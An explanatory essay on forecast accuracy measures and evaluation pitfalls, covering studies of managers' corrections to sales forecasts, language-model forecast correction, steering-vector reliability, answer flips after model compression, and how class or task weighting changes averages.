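Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different denominator. They take the data that were available for building the forecast and calculate how far off the naive forecast would have been on average. This gives one number per series, the naive MAE, and they divide every error in the series by it:

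MASE = mean of |error| / naive MAE of the series

If shampoo sales had typically changed by 100 bottles from month to month and razor sales by 10 boxes, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) would be 1.00 for the software's forecasts and 0.85 for the corrected ones.

MASE's main advantage is that it can almost always be calculated. Hyndman and Koehler tried common measures on three real series: one from a forecasting competition, the monthly stock returns of Disney, and sales of a lubricant in large containers. The data included zeros, negative values and consecutive months with the same value. Of the measures suitable for comparing different series, only MASE gave a usable number for all three. It is undefined only if a series never changed in the past, because then the naive MAE is zero.

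The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether two forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. It divides the average difference between their losses by the standard error of that average and compares the result with a normal distribution. Franses (2015) argues in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that the test is valid only if the losses have a finite mean and variance. Percentage errors and relative errors may not have these, because their denominators can come arbitrarily close to zero.

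Franses simulated two equally accurate forecasting models 10,000 times. The test statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but was far from normal for percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast.

This is a good reason not to run the test on raw ratios, but a weaker argument for MASE in particular. Within one series, MASE divides every error by the same constant, which cancels out of the test, so the result is the same as for plain absolute errors. The simulation is also not evidence against using logarithms of ratios, which GMRAE averages. Davydenko and Fildes found that a distribution with finite variance described those logarithms adequately in their sales data.

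A series with a small naive MAE can still dominate the average MASE. If razor sales had previously changed by only 2 boxes a month, MASE would be 3.00 for the software and 3.05 for the corrected forecasts, so the corrections would appear harmful. Short series are especially likely to have a small naive MAE by chance.

Davydenko and Fildes also show that MASE is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios. Each ratio is the forecast's MAE on one series divided by the naive MAE, and series with more forecasts get more weight. MASE therefore has the same problem as averaging the ratios 1/2 and 2, which gives 1.25. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the naive forecast was better on average. This matters less when we compare two methods by their MASE, as we did with the software and the managers, because neither is the baseline and both have the same denominators, which then act only as weights.

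Hewamalage and colleagues add that MASE is hard to explain to people in business, and that it can be far above 1 for forecasts many months ahead simply because the naive forecast in the denominator is for only one month ahead.

### The average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes recommend a measure that uses an arithmetic mean within each series and a geometric mean across series. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, set out the steps:

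1. For each series i, calculate the MAE of the forecasts and the MAE of the baseline over the same nᵢ periods.
2. Divide the first by the second to get the relative MAE, rᵢ.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts:

AvgRelMAE = exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ)

In our example, r is 60/100 = 0.6 for shampoo and 11/10 = 1.1 for razors, so AvgRelMAE is √(0.6 × 1.1) = 0.81, an improvement of 19%. The real managers' corrections improved forecasts by 10% when measured with this kind of average.

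AvgRelMAE doesn't depend on units, and it works even when a month has no sales or a single forecast is perfect. Large errors count in full within a series. Swapping the forecast and the baseline inverts the score, as it should, so 0.81 becomes 1/0.81.

AvgRelMAE still can't handle a series on which either method has zero error in every period. It also needs several forecasts per series. With only one, the relative MAE is the ratio of two single errors, so AvgRelMAE becomes GMRAE and has the same problems with errors that happen to be very small or very large. Davydenko and Fildes found that the resulting bias shrinks quickly as the number of forecasts per series grows, and is usually negligible with more than about five.

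They also suggest leaving out the 5% of series with the highest weighted log ratios and the 5% with the lowest if there are outliers, and report that any share between 2% and 10% works reasonably well. This makes the estimate more stable, but if the outliers are the products on which managers did the most damage, rather than data errors, it also removes information the company should have.

The more basic limitation is that AvgRelMAE ignores how large the errors are in absolute terms. Suppose corrections change the average error on two products as follows, with equally many forecasts for each:

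| | Error before | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small product | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Large product | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1,010 | 1,505 | 1.49 |

AvgRelMAE is √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.87, an improvement of 13%, but the total error rose by 49%. If a unit of either product costs about the same, the company should not consider this an improvement.

The weights matter more here than the use of a geometric mean. The total is an average of the two ratios, weighted by each product's baseline error, so the large product counts 100 times as much as the small one. A geometric mean with the same weights is 1.48, almost the same as the total. An unweighted arithmetic mean is exactly 1.00, so it also does not show the damage.

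Armstrong and Collopy had already noted this problem with relative errors in general. Cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, although the first removes four times as many units of error. They recommended relative measures for comparing forecasting methods but concluded that such measures are usually unsuitable for managers' decisions. Davydenko and Fildes accept that a company may sometimes want to weight products by something like profitability.

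### What forecasting benchmarks do now

Recent benchmarks for AI forecasting models average scaled errors with a geometric mean. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 forecasting tasks. For each task, it divides the model's MASE by the MASE of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. It then takes the geometric mean of the 100 ratios and subtracts it from 1 to get a "skill score", so a score of 0.2 means an average error reduction of 20%. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also takes a geometric mean of such MASE ratios. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of what happens after an intervention, uses the same skill score with a plain naive baseline.

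These benchmarks still need a way to handle zeros. Shchur and colleagues replace ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 100 with 100. They note that the choice of baseline can affect the ranking of models if any ratio falls outside these limits. *This Time is Different* (2025), which tests models on data from monitoring computer systems, adds 0.00001 to each error score before taking the geometric mean. It does this because some series stay flat for long stretches, and a model can forecast them perfectly.

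How we handle zero errors can change the average a lot. Suppose a model matches the baseline on nine tasks and makes no error on the tenth. The geometric mean is 0.63 (a 37% improvement) with a lower limit of 0.01, 0.32 (a 68% improvement) with the small constant, and 1.00 (no improvement) if we leave out the tenth task.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models can predict the course of other models' training runs. In 17 of its 150 reinforcement learning runs, the quantity to be predicted never moved from its last observed value, so a naive forecast would have had zero error. The study excludes these problematic runs for every method, which keeps the comparison fair, but the score then doesn't cover cases where the right prediction is that nothing will change.

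In the study, rankings of the prediction methods by relative error at the end of a run mostly agreed with rankings by MAE, with an average correlation of 0.77. But in one group of fine-tuning runs the correlation was only 0.24, because several runs ended near zero, which made the relative error unstable.

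## Did managers' corrections improve sales forecasts?

Many companies pay people to correct their software's sales forecasts, but two large studies from around 2010 had conflicting results on whether this helps. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, corrections made forecasts more accurate on average. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, studied a pharmaceutical company with local managers in 35 countries. They concluded that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the software's, and more often worse.

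The two studies covered different products and managers, so we can't tell by comparing them whether the choice of measure affected the results. The four-company study used MAPE and the median percentage error. Franses and Legerstee squared the percentage errors before averaging them, which gives even more influence to a few months with very low sales. Davydenko and Fildes could test the effect of the measure more directly because they applied many measures to the same forecasts.

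### The same corrections under eight measures

Their data came from one of the four companies, the maker of household products, and covered 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products. Managers changed 4,779 of them. They raised 3,394 forecasts, by about 51% on average, and lowered 1,385, by about 25%.

The table shows the error of the software's forecast before and after correction. Lower is better throughout. MAD/Mean is the average error divided by the product's average sales.

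| Measure | All corrections | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% → 56.9% | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 34.5% → 37.2% | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% |
| Median percentage error | 25.0% → 20.0% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| MASE | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| MAD/Mean | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| MAD/Mean, 5% trimmed | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
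| GMRAE | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.70 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

Downward corrections improved the forecasts by every measure. The measures gave different results for upward corrections, which made up 71% of the total. They increased the error by 58% according to MAPE, left it unchanged according to MASE, and reduced it by 4% according to AvgRelMAE and by 19% according to the median percentage error.

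Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied the same four companies and found that corrections lowered MAPE by 3.6 percentage points everywhere except at a retailer. If the other three companies had banned upward corrections, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin thought a ban unrealistic for most companies, but they advised raising forecasts only with care.

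If the managers had made only their downward corrections for the household products, MAPE on these 4,779 forecasts would have been about 41%, far better than the 57% they achieved. By AvgRelMAE, however, a ban on upward corrections would have lost the company a 4% improvement. That loss is small enough that a ban might still be sensible if upward corrections take up a lot of the managers' time, but the case for it is much weaker than it looks under MAPE.

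### Why MAPE counts against upward corrections

Managers usually raise a forecast because they expect something, such as a promotion, to increase demand. The correction removes a large error if they are right and adds one if they are wrong. MAPE divides each error by actual demand, so an error removed when demand is high counts for less than an equal error added when demand is low.

Suppose the software forecasts 100 units for each of two months, and demand turns out to be 200 in one and 50 in the other:

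| Forecast for both months | Error when demand is 200 | Error when demand is 50 | Mean error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 100 | 100 (50%) | 50 (100%) | 75 | 75% |
| Raised to 150 | 50 (25%) | 100 (200%) | 75 | 112.5% |
| Lowered to 50 | 150 (75%) | 0 (0%) | 75 | 37.5% |

Neither correction changes the mean error. But MAPE rises by half when the managers raise the forecasts, and falls by half when they lower them.

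Davydenko and Fildes checked whether the real data followed this pattern. For each product, they calculated the rank correlation between demand and the number of units by which a correction reduced the error. It averaged about 0.47 for upward corrections and −0.44 for downward ones. So upward corrections tended to help more when demand was high, and downward ones when it was low. MAPE therefore understates the benefit of upward corrections and overstates that of downward ones.

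The software's own errors also support this. Its MAPE was 70% when managers lowered the forecast and 39% when they raised it, but its MASE was almost the same in both groups (0.95 and 0.97). Relative to each product's usual changes in sales, the software's errors in units were about the same size, but low demand made the percentage errors much larger in the group where managers lowered the forecast.

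Davydenko and Fildes found that leaving out cases with demand below 10 units did not solve the problem, because the error was still larger than the demand in many of the remaining cases.

### Outliers and averages

Trimming leaves out a fixed share of the most extreme values before averaging. After trimming, the corrections still make the forecasts look worse under MAPE, which rises from 34.5% to 37.2%. But trimming reverses the result for MAD/Mean. Corrections raised it from 0.36 to 0.37 with all the data, but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.31 without the most extreme 5%.

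Davydenko and Fildes conclude that MAD/Mean is too unstable to rely on. Trimming lowered the average by 0.06 for the corrected forecasts and by only 0.03 for the software's, so the extreme errors were larger after correction. If those errors left the company with warehouses full of unsold products, it should find out which corrections caused them rather than trim them away.

The result also changed sign between two versions of the study. The earlier version, *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010), calculated MASE by dividing by the software's average error on each product. By that measure, corrections made forecasts slightly worse, raising MASE from 1.00 to 1.02. The later article divided by the naive forecast's error instead, and corrections improved MASE from 0.96 to 0.90.

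When the software's error is the denominator, MASE differs from AvgRelMAE only in using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one. The corrections look harmful with the arithmetic mean (MASE is 1.02) but helpful with the geometric mean (AvgRelMAE is 0.90).

The arithmetic mean of 1.02 is not a good reason to prefer the software, because the arithmetic mean would also make undoing the managers' corrections look harmful, as it did with the ratios 1/2 and 2. Undoing them inverts each ratio, which gives a geometric mean of 1/0.90 = 1.11. The arithmetic mean can't be lower than that, so undoing the corrections would look at least 11% worse.

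### How often did a correction help?

A simpler approach is to count how many corrections brought the forecast closer to actual demand. This avoids having to choose a denominator, because for a single forecast the same error is smaller under every measure.

| | Corrections | Improved the forecast | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 3,394 | 1,815 | 53.5% | 51.8% to 55.2% |
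| Downward | 1,385 | 915 | 66.1% | 63.5% to 68.6% |
| All | 4,779 | 2,730 | 57.1% | 55.7% to 58.5% |

Both kinds of correction improved forecasts more than half the time, though upward corrections only barely did. This count leaves out how much each correction helped or hurt, so forecasts can get worse on average even when most corrections help. That seems to be roughly what happened with upward corrections, because some of the failures were large, especially as a percentage of demand.

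The managers' downward corrections clearly improved the forecasts. Their upward corrections probably made little difference on average, and a company hurt mainly by large forecast errors may have been better off without the upward corrections.

### What were the managers trying to forecast?

In Fildes and Goodwin's study, the retailer's upward corrections raised MAPE from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, rather than expected demand. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that would cover all but the most extreme demand.

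Forecast error was therefore the wrong outcome for judging these corrections. A fairer test would have measured how often products ran out and how much stock was left over. But Fildes and Goodwin still fault the retailer, which had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable or checked whether the corrections led to too much stock. Other managers could also easily mistake the corrected numbers for forecasts of expected demand.

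This confusion also occurs outside that one company. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which forecasters took product availability targets into account even when told to predict only the most likely demand. In their own experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, high targets led people to overestimate demand, and more so during promotions. Some of the errors that studies attribute to optimism may therefore come from people trying to avoid empty shelves.

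*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) cites a survey of 42 of the pharmaceutical company's experts, in which 22 indicated that they didn't use the software's forecast as an input. If a manager ignores that forecast, the difference between it and the manager's own isn't a correction. Comparing the two can still show which was more accurate, but it can't show what happens when a manager starts from the software's number and changes it.

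The conflict between the two original studies is only partly resolved. Davydenko and Fildes showed that the choice of measure alone can reverse the conclusion, but they used the household products data, so the pharmaceutical managers' corrected forecasts may still have been less accurate than their software's.

### What later company studies found

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Corrections typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and reduced bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low, for only just over half. Upward corrections were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when they were large.

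The results varied a lot between datasets. Citing a 2023 version of the study, Fahimnia and colleagues give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy. These figures appear to be the shares of products whose forecasts improved. If so, the overall average is a poor guide to whether corrections help at a particular company.

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, such as a competitor's plans. Access to such information is one argument for human correction, but the forecasters seemed to react to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value.

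Other studies that Fahimnia and colleagues review give a mixed picture:

- Syntetos and colleagues found in 2010 that corrections improved accuracy at a pharmaceutical company, and also had a significant effect on stock and product availability.
- Trapero and colleagues found in 2013 that corrections for promotions could help but were often too large.
- Van den Broeke and colleagues found in 2019 that corrections became larger and more often upward as the time of sale approached, without becoming consistently more accurate.

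### Language models as correctors

Language models can now make these corrections too. In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) start with a forecast from Chronos-2. This model was trained on large collections of time series and predicts a quantity from its past values alone. They then give the forecast to a language model, GPT-5 mini, along with other relevant information. For electricity prices, this might be the expected demand for power and amount of wind.

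The language model judges whether each piece of information should raise or lower the forecast, and how strongly, then chooses the size of the correction. Once the actual values are known, it generates four alternative sets of judgments, works out the correction that would follow from each, and compares them with the original. The system stores the best one in memory for later forecasts only if it would have improved on the uncorrected forecast.

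Kwon and colleagues report the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). The table shows how much the corrections changed each, compared with Chronos-2 alone:

| Data | MSE, no memory | MAE, no memory | MSE, with memory | MAE, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic electricity prices | −14% | +4% | −22% | −4% |
| US electricity prices | −17% | −5% | −29% | −14% |
| Belgian electricity prices | −5% | +6% | −6% | −3% |
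| French electricity prices | −6% | +9% | −6% | −2% |
| German electricity prices | −28% | −12% | −29% | −15% |
| Austrian electricity use | +16% | +10% | −17% | −10% |
| Sales in ten shops | 0% | +6% | −29% | −9% |

With the memory, corrections helped on every dataset by both measures. The improvements in MSE look much larger partly because squaring magnifies them. If every error shrinks by 10%, MSE falls by 19%.

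Without the memory, the corrections lowered MSE but raised MAE on the Nordic, Belgian and French price datasets. This can happen when corrections reduce a few very large errors and increase many small ones. For example, if errors of 1, 1 and 10 become 4, 4 and 6, MSE falls from 34 to 23 but MAE rises from 4 to 4.7. A power company that loses most of its money in rare price spikes might prefer the corrected forecasts, but one that loses the same amount for every unit of error would be better off with the original ones.

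Kwon and colleagues also looked at the system's failures on US electricity prices and found three main types. In the first, the language model moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that managers did the same in more than a third of their upward corrections at the three companies other than the retailer. In the second, the original forecast was already close and the correction made it worse. In the third, the forecast was too low for part of the day and too high for another part, but the language model corrected it mostly in one direction. In many of these cases, similar days in the past had supported the correction, so the mistake would have been hard to spot in advance.

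### Which baseline should a combination beat?

Most of these studies compare the corrected forecast with the software's forecast. Studies of people working with AI can also use the person working alone as the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the combination looks like a success.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, all using AI systems from before mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to fall short of the better one when that was the AI, and to beat it when that was the person. So an experiment that only compares a doctor's performance with and without AI can show a large improvement even if the AI would have done better by itself.

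The household products study is missing the other comparison. The corrected forecasts beat the software's by some measures, but we don't know how well the managers would have forecast without the software.

A company can also test whether a simple adjustment would make the corrected forecasts more accurate. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that the managers' forecasts became more accurate when their corrections were given less weight. If the software forecasts 100 and the manager 150, giving the correction half its weight means using 125. Fildes and colleagues likewise improved corrected forecasts with a statistical procedure that removes bias. So even when corrections improve on the software's forecasts, there may be a better way to use what the managers know.

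The baseline matters just as much for JudgeCast. Chronos-2 can take in the additional information directly, without a language model. Kwon and colleagues tested this on two datasets and also shifted one of the inputs by 12 hours to see what happens when the information is unreliable:

| | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2, with the additional information | JudgeCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic prices, MSE | 25.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
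| German prices, MSE | 224.2 | 73.2 | 158.7 |
| Nordic prices, input shifted, MSE | 25.1 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Nordic prices, input shifted, MAE | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| German prices, input shifted, MSE | 224.2 | 195.9 | 186.0 |
| German prices, input shifted, MAE | 9.79 | 9.04 | 9.40 |

With correct inputs, the language model's corrections improved on the forecast from past values, but giving Chronos-2 the same information was simpler and worked much better. On German prices, JudgeCast's MSE was more than twice that of Chronos-2 with this information.

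With the shifted input, JudgeCast had the lowest MSE on both datasets, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that it handles unreliable information better. But Chronos-2 with the additional information still had a lower MAE than JudgeCast on both datasets, and on Nordic prices, even Chronos-2 with past values alone did.

JudgeCast was more accurate than the simpler alternative on three other forecasting tasks: Covid cases, deaths and hospital admissions in the UK; orders at an online grocer; and sales at Walmart. The additional information made Chronos-2's forecasts worse on these tasks, while JudgeCast used it to improve them by both measures. At the grocer, for example, MAE was 546 orders with past values only, 586 when Chronos-2 also received the additional information, and 524 with JudgeCast.

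## What can an average effect hide?

The managers' upward corrections to sales forecasts made little difference on average, although just over half of them helped. An average effect near zero can mean that an intervention did almost nothing, or that it did a lot of good and about as much harm. An average also depends on the weight given to each group of items, and it can change just because the intervention changed which items the researcher scores.

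### Steering that pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of two-answer questions. One set tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They built each steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between the target answer and the other answer over many questions. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line through the logit differences between the two answers. An upward slope means the vector pushes the model towards the target answer.

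For many individual questions the line sloped downward, meaning that the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way. In several sets, this happened for almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues tested two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and found that the same sets tended to be hard to steer in both.

Part of the explanation is that the vectors also affected which option the model favoured regardless of its content. Suppose a vector adds 1 logit to the target answer and 2 logits to whichever answer is labelled B. If the target is B in half of the questions, the logit difference rises by 3 on those and falls by 1 on the rest. The average effect of +1 looks like success, but the vector moved the model away from the target on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found this problem even though they had randomized the labels so that the target was A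 as often as B. Labels and "Yes"/"No" wording explained much of the variation in some sets and little of it in others.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a simpler measure. For each question, they calculated the paired difference:

Δ = (logit difference with steering) − (logit difference without steering)

They then reported the share of questions with Δ below 0, alongside the average. They made vectors for 36 of these sets in Llama 2 7B, using seven kinds of training prompt. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. All seven kinds of prompt had a positive average effect, but about a third of the questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. A vector pointing in a random direction would push about half of the questions the wrong way on average.

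### What predicts reliable steering?

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the details.

One is directional agreement. The steering vector is an average of differences in activations, one per training question. If these differences point in many directions, the average may represent hardly any of them. Braun measured agreement by the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

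The other is separability. Braun projected the activations for target answers and other answers onto the line along which the vector points, and calculated

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2 and the groups overlap only moderately. If the standard deviation is 4, d′ is 0.5 and the groups mostly overlap. Steering tended to be more reliable when d′ was higher.

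Researchers can calculate both numbers before steering and use them as an early warning that a set of questions will be hard to steer. However, the numbers don't predict which questions within the set will move the wrong way. The evidence is also limited to one model and to questions with two answers.

Steering can also fail when a model's activations represent a concept clearly, but in a direction that has little influence on the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined this problem across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and found that steering tended to work better when the model's output layer could decode the concept more directly from the activations.

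Steering harder can reduce the share of resistant prompts while making the model worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

### Fixed and broken answers

The model's answer can stay the same even when Δ is negative, because the target answer may still be ahead. A count of how many answers the intervention fixed and how many it broke is often more useful to users.

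Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, report both. They steered a small model to follow the text in its prompt when that text contradicts what the model memorized in training. Converted from percentages into counts, their results on 137 questions were:

| | Helped | Hurt | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 20 | 14 | 0 | +14 |
| Steering, strength 25 | 16 | 2 | +14 |
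| Random vector of matched size | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The two strengths have the same average effect, a gain of 10.2 percentage points. But at strength 20 nobody would lose an answer they had before, while at strength 25 two more questions improve and two get worse. (Whether differences this small could be chance is a matter for a paired test.)

In *Mechanist* (2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues calculate the net gain as

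change in accuracy = (number fixed − number broken) / number of items

One intervention targets prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", where the model must give either the true location or the one James believes. The intervention amplifies a few attention heads, depending on which answer the prompt calls for. In three sizes of the open model Pythia, from smallest to largest, the net gains were 15.3%, 8.8% and 3.5%. The intervention made 1.4%, 1.4% and 1.1% of the answers that had been right wrong.

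The net gain is a share of all items, while the break rate is a share of only those the model originally got right. In the smallest model, the intervention therefore broke at most 1.4% of all answers. It must have fixed between 15.3% and 16.7%, so almost all of its effect was improvement.

### Level accuracy, different answers

Compressing a model can fix about as many answers as it breaks. To make a model cheaper to run, companies store its weights with less precision, and they usually check that accuracy on standard tests stays about the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six such methods on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

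Compression fixes about as many answers as it breaks. This is surprising because, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer breaks it, while a change to a wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of fixing it. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to models being less confident when they are wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probability of the top option exceeded that of the next by 0.76 on average when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often. One compression method changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

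Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression makes 30 of those answers wrong and changes 53 of the wrong ones. The other options aren't equally likely, so assume that half of the 53 become right, rather than one in three. Compression then fixes about 26 answers, and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points even though about 56 answers switched between right and wrong.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right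 to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

The cancellation matters even more when a researcher compares two compressed models with each other. Singh compared two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 mathematics problems. GPTQ's accuracy was only 0.58 points higher, but 9.12% of answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ. Both methods use a small sample of text to calibrate the compression. In five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher.

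Some decisions flip even without an intervention. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studies how far a small decision-making model can shrink before its decisions change. To account for these flips, it reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders and counts how many decisions flip. This count is a noise floor to compare with the flips after compression.

How much flips matter depends on the aim. Users of a compressed model usually want it to behave like the original while using less compute, so even a corrected answer shows that the copy is inexact. Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation. If the aim is to improve a model, researchers want corrected answers and should count them separately from newly wrong ones.

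### How much should each class count?

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained several models to reason in Greek. In one of their tests, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given some premises. The three classes contain 891, 270 and 165 items, so a model that always gives the most common answer scores 67%. If we instead average the accuracies for the three classes, the same model scores (100 + 0 + 0)/3 = 33%.

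An intervention could exploit this by accident. Suppose it turns a model with some ability to reason into one that always gives the most common answer (the "before" figures are invented):

| | Class of 891 | Class of 270 | Class of 165 | Accuracy over all items | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 57% |
| After | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% |

By accuracy over all items the intervention helped, although the model no longer does the task. The average over classes makes the damage obvious.

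Averaging over classes has drawbacks too. It gives each item in the smallest class 5.4 times the weight of one in the largest, and it can hide which class changed. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated a training run with a different random seed, accuracy on the "true" items fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same. They found that the model had started answering "unknown" where it used to answer "true". The drop in that one class would lower the average over classes by 22 points, which could be mistaken for a general loss of reasoning ability. They advise reading the accuracy for each class rather than the mean.

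### How much should each task count?

Tests with many tasks have a similar problem, especially if scores have no upper limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined results on Atari video games, where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Two methods scored above 50 on the game James Bond. The test has 55 games, so James Bond alone adds at least 0.9 to each method's mean score, almost as much as playing every game at human level would.

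Researchers often used the median instead, but a method can score zero on nearly half of the games without lowering its median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. They found that the ranking of methods changed with the choice of summary. An invented example with eight games shows how each summary can pick a different winner:

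| Method | Scores, lowest to highest | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 20 | **2.85** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.56 | **0.90** | 0.68 |
| C | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

Method A excels at one game, method B fails completely at three, and method C is decent at all of them. Most people would probably choose C. But the interquartile mean can hide failures too. If C's two lowest scores fell to zero, its interquartile mean would still be 0.80.

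Agarwal and colleagues also calculate the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, which is human level. Scores above 1 don't affect it. Some newer methods ranked worse by this measure than by the median or interquartile mean, apparently because they had got worse at games they already played badly. Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing such differences by plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

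Some later studies have adopted the interquartile mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses it as the main measure for agents playing modified Atari games. Some games have more modified versions than others, so the study first averages the results across each game's versions. Otherwise, games with more versions would count for more.

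### When the intervention changes which items count

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After steering, 40 of its outputs are incoherent, and the researcher discards them because they contain no answer to score. Of the remaining 60 answers, 42 are right:

| | Unchanged model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 100 | 60 |
| Right answers | 60 | 42 |
| Accuracy among scored answers | 60% | 70% |
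| Right answers per 100 questions | 60 | 42 |

Accuracy rose by 10 points, yet users get 18 fewer right answers. The steered model may not even be better on the 60 questions it still answers coherently. If it became incoherent mostly on hard questions, the unchanged model might have got 48 of those 60 right and only 12 of the other 40. Accuracy on the 60 questions would then have fallen from 80% to 70%.

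Gupta and Gupta found this kind of error in their own work. They had measured how often the model followed the prompt rather than its memory:

rate = follows prompt / (follows prompt + follows memory)

The rate excluded outputs that settled on neither answer, and steering changed how many of those there were. In one comparison, they made up 41% of outputs when the researchers subtracted their steering vector and 27% when they subtracted a random one. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 outputs follow the prompt and 20 follow memory, and that the intervention reduces these to 40 and 15. The rate of following the prompt falls only from 75% (60 of 80) to 73% (40 of 55), although the number of outputs that follow it falls by a third.

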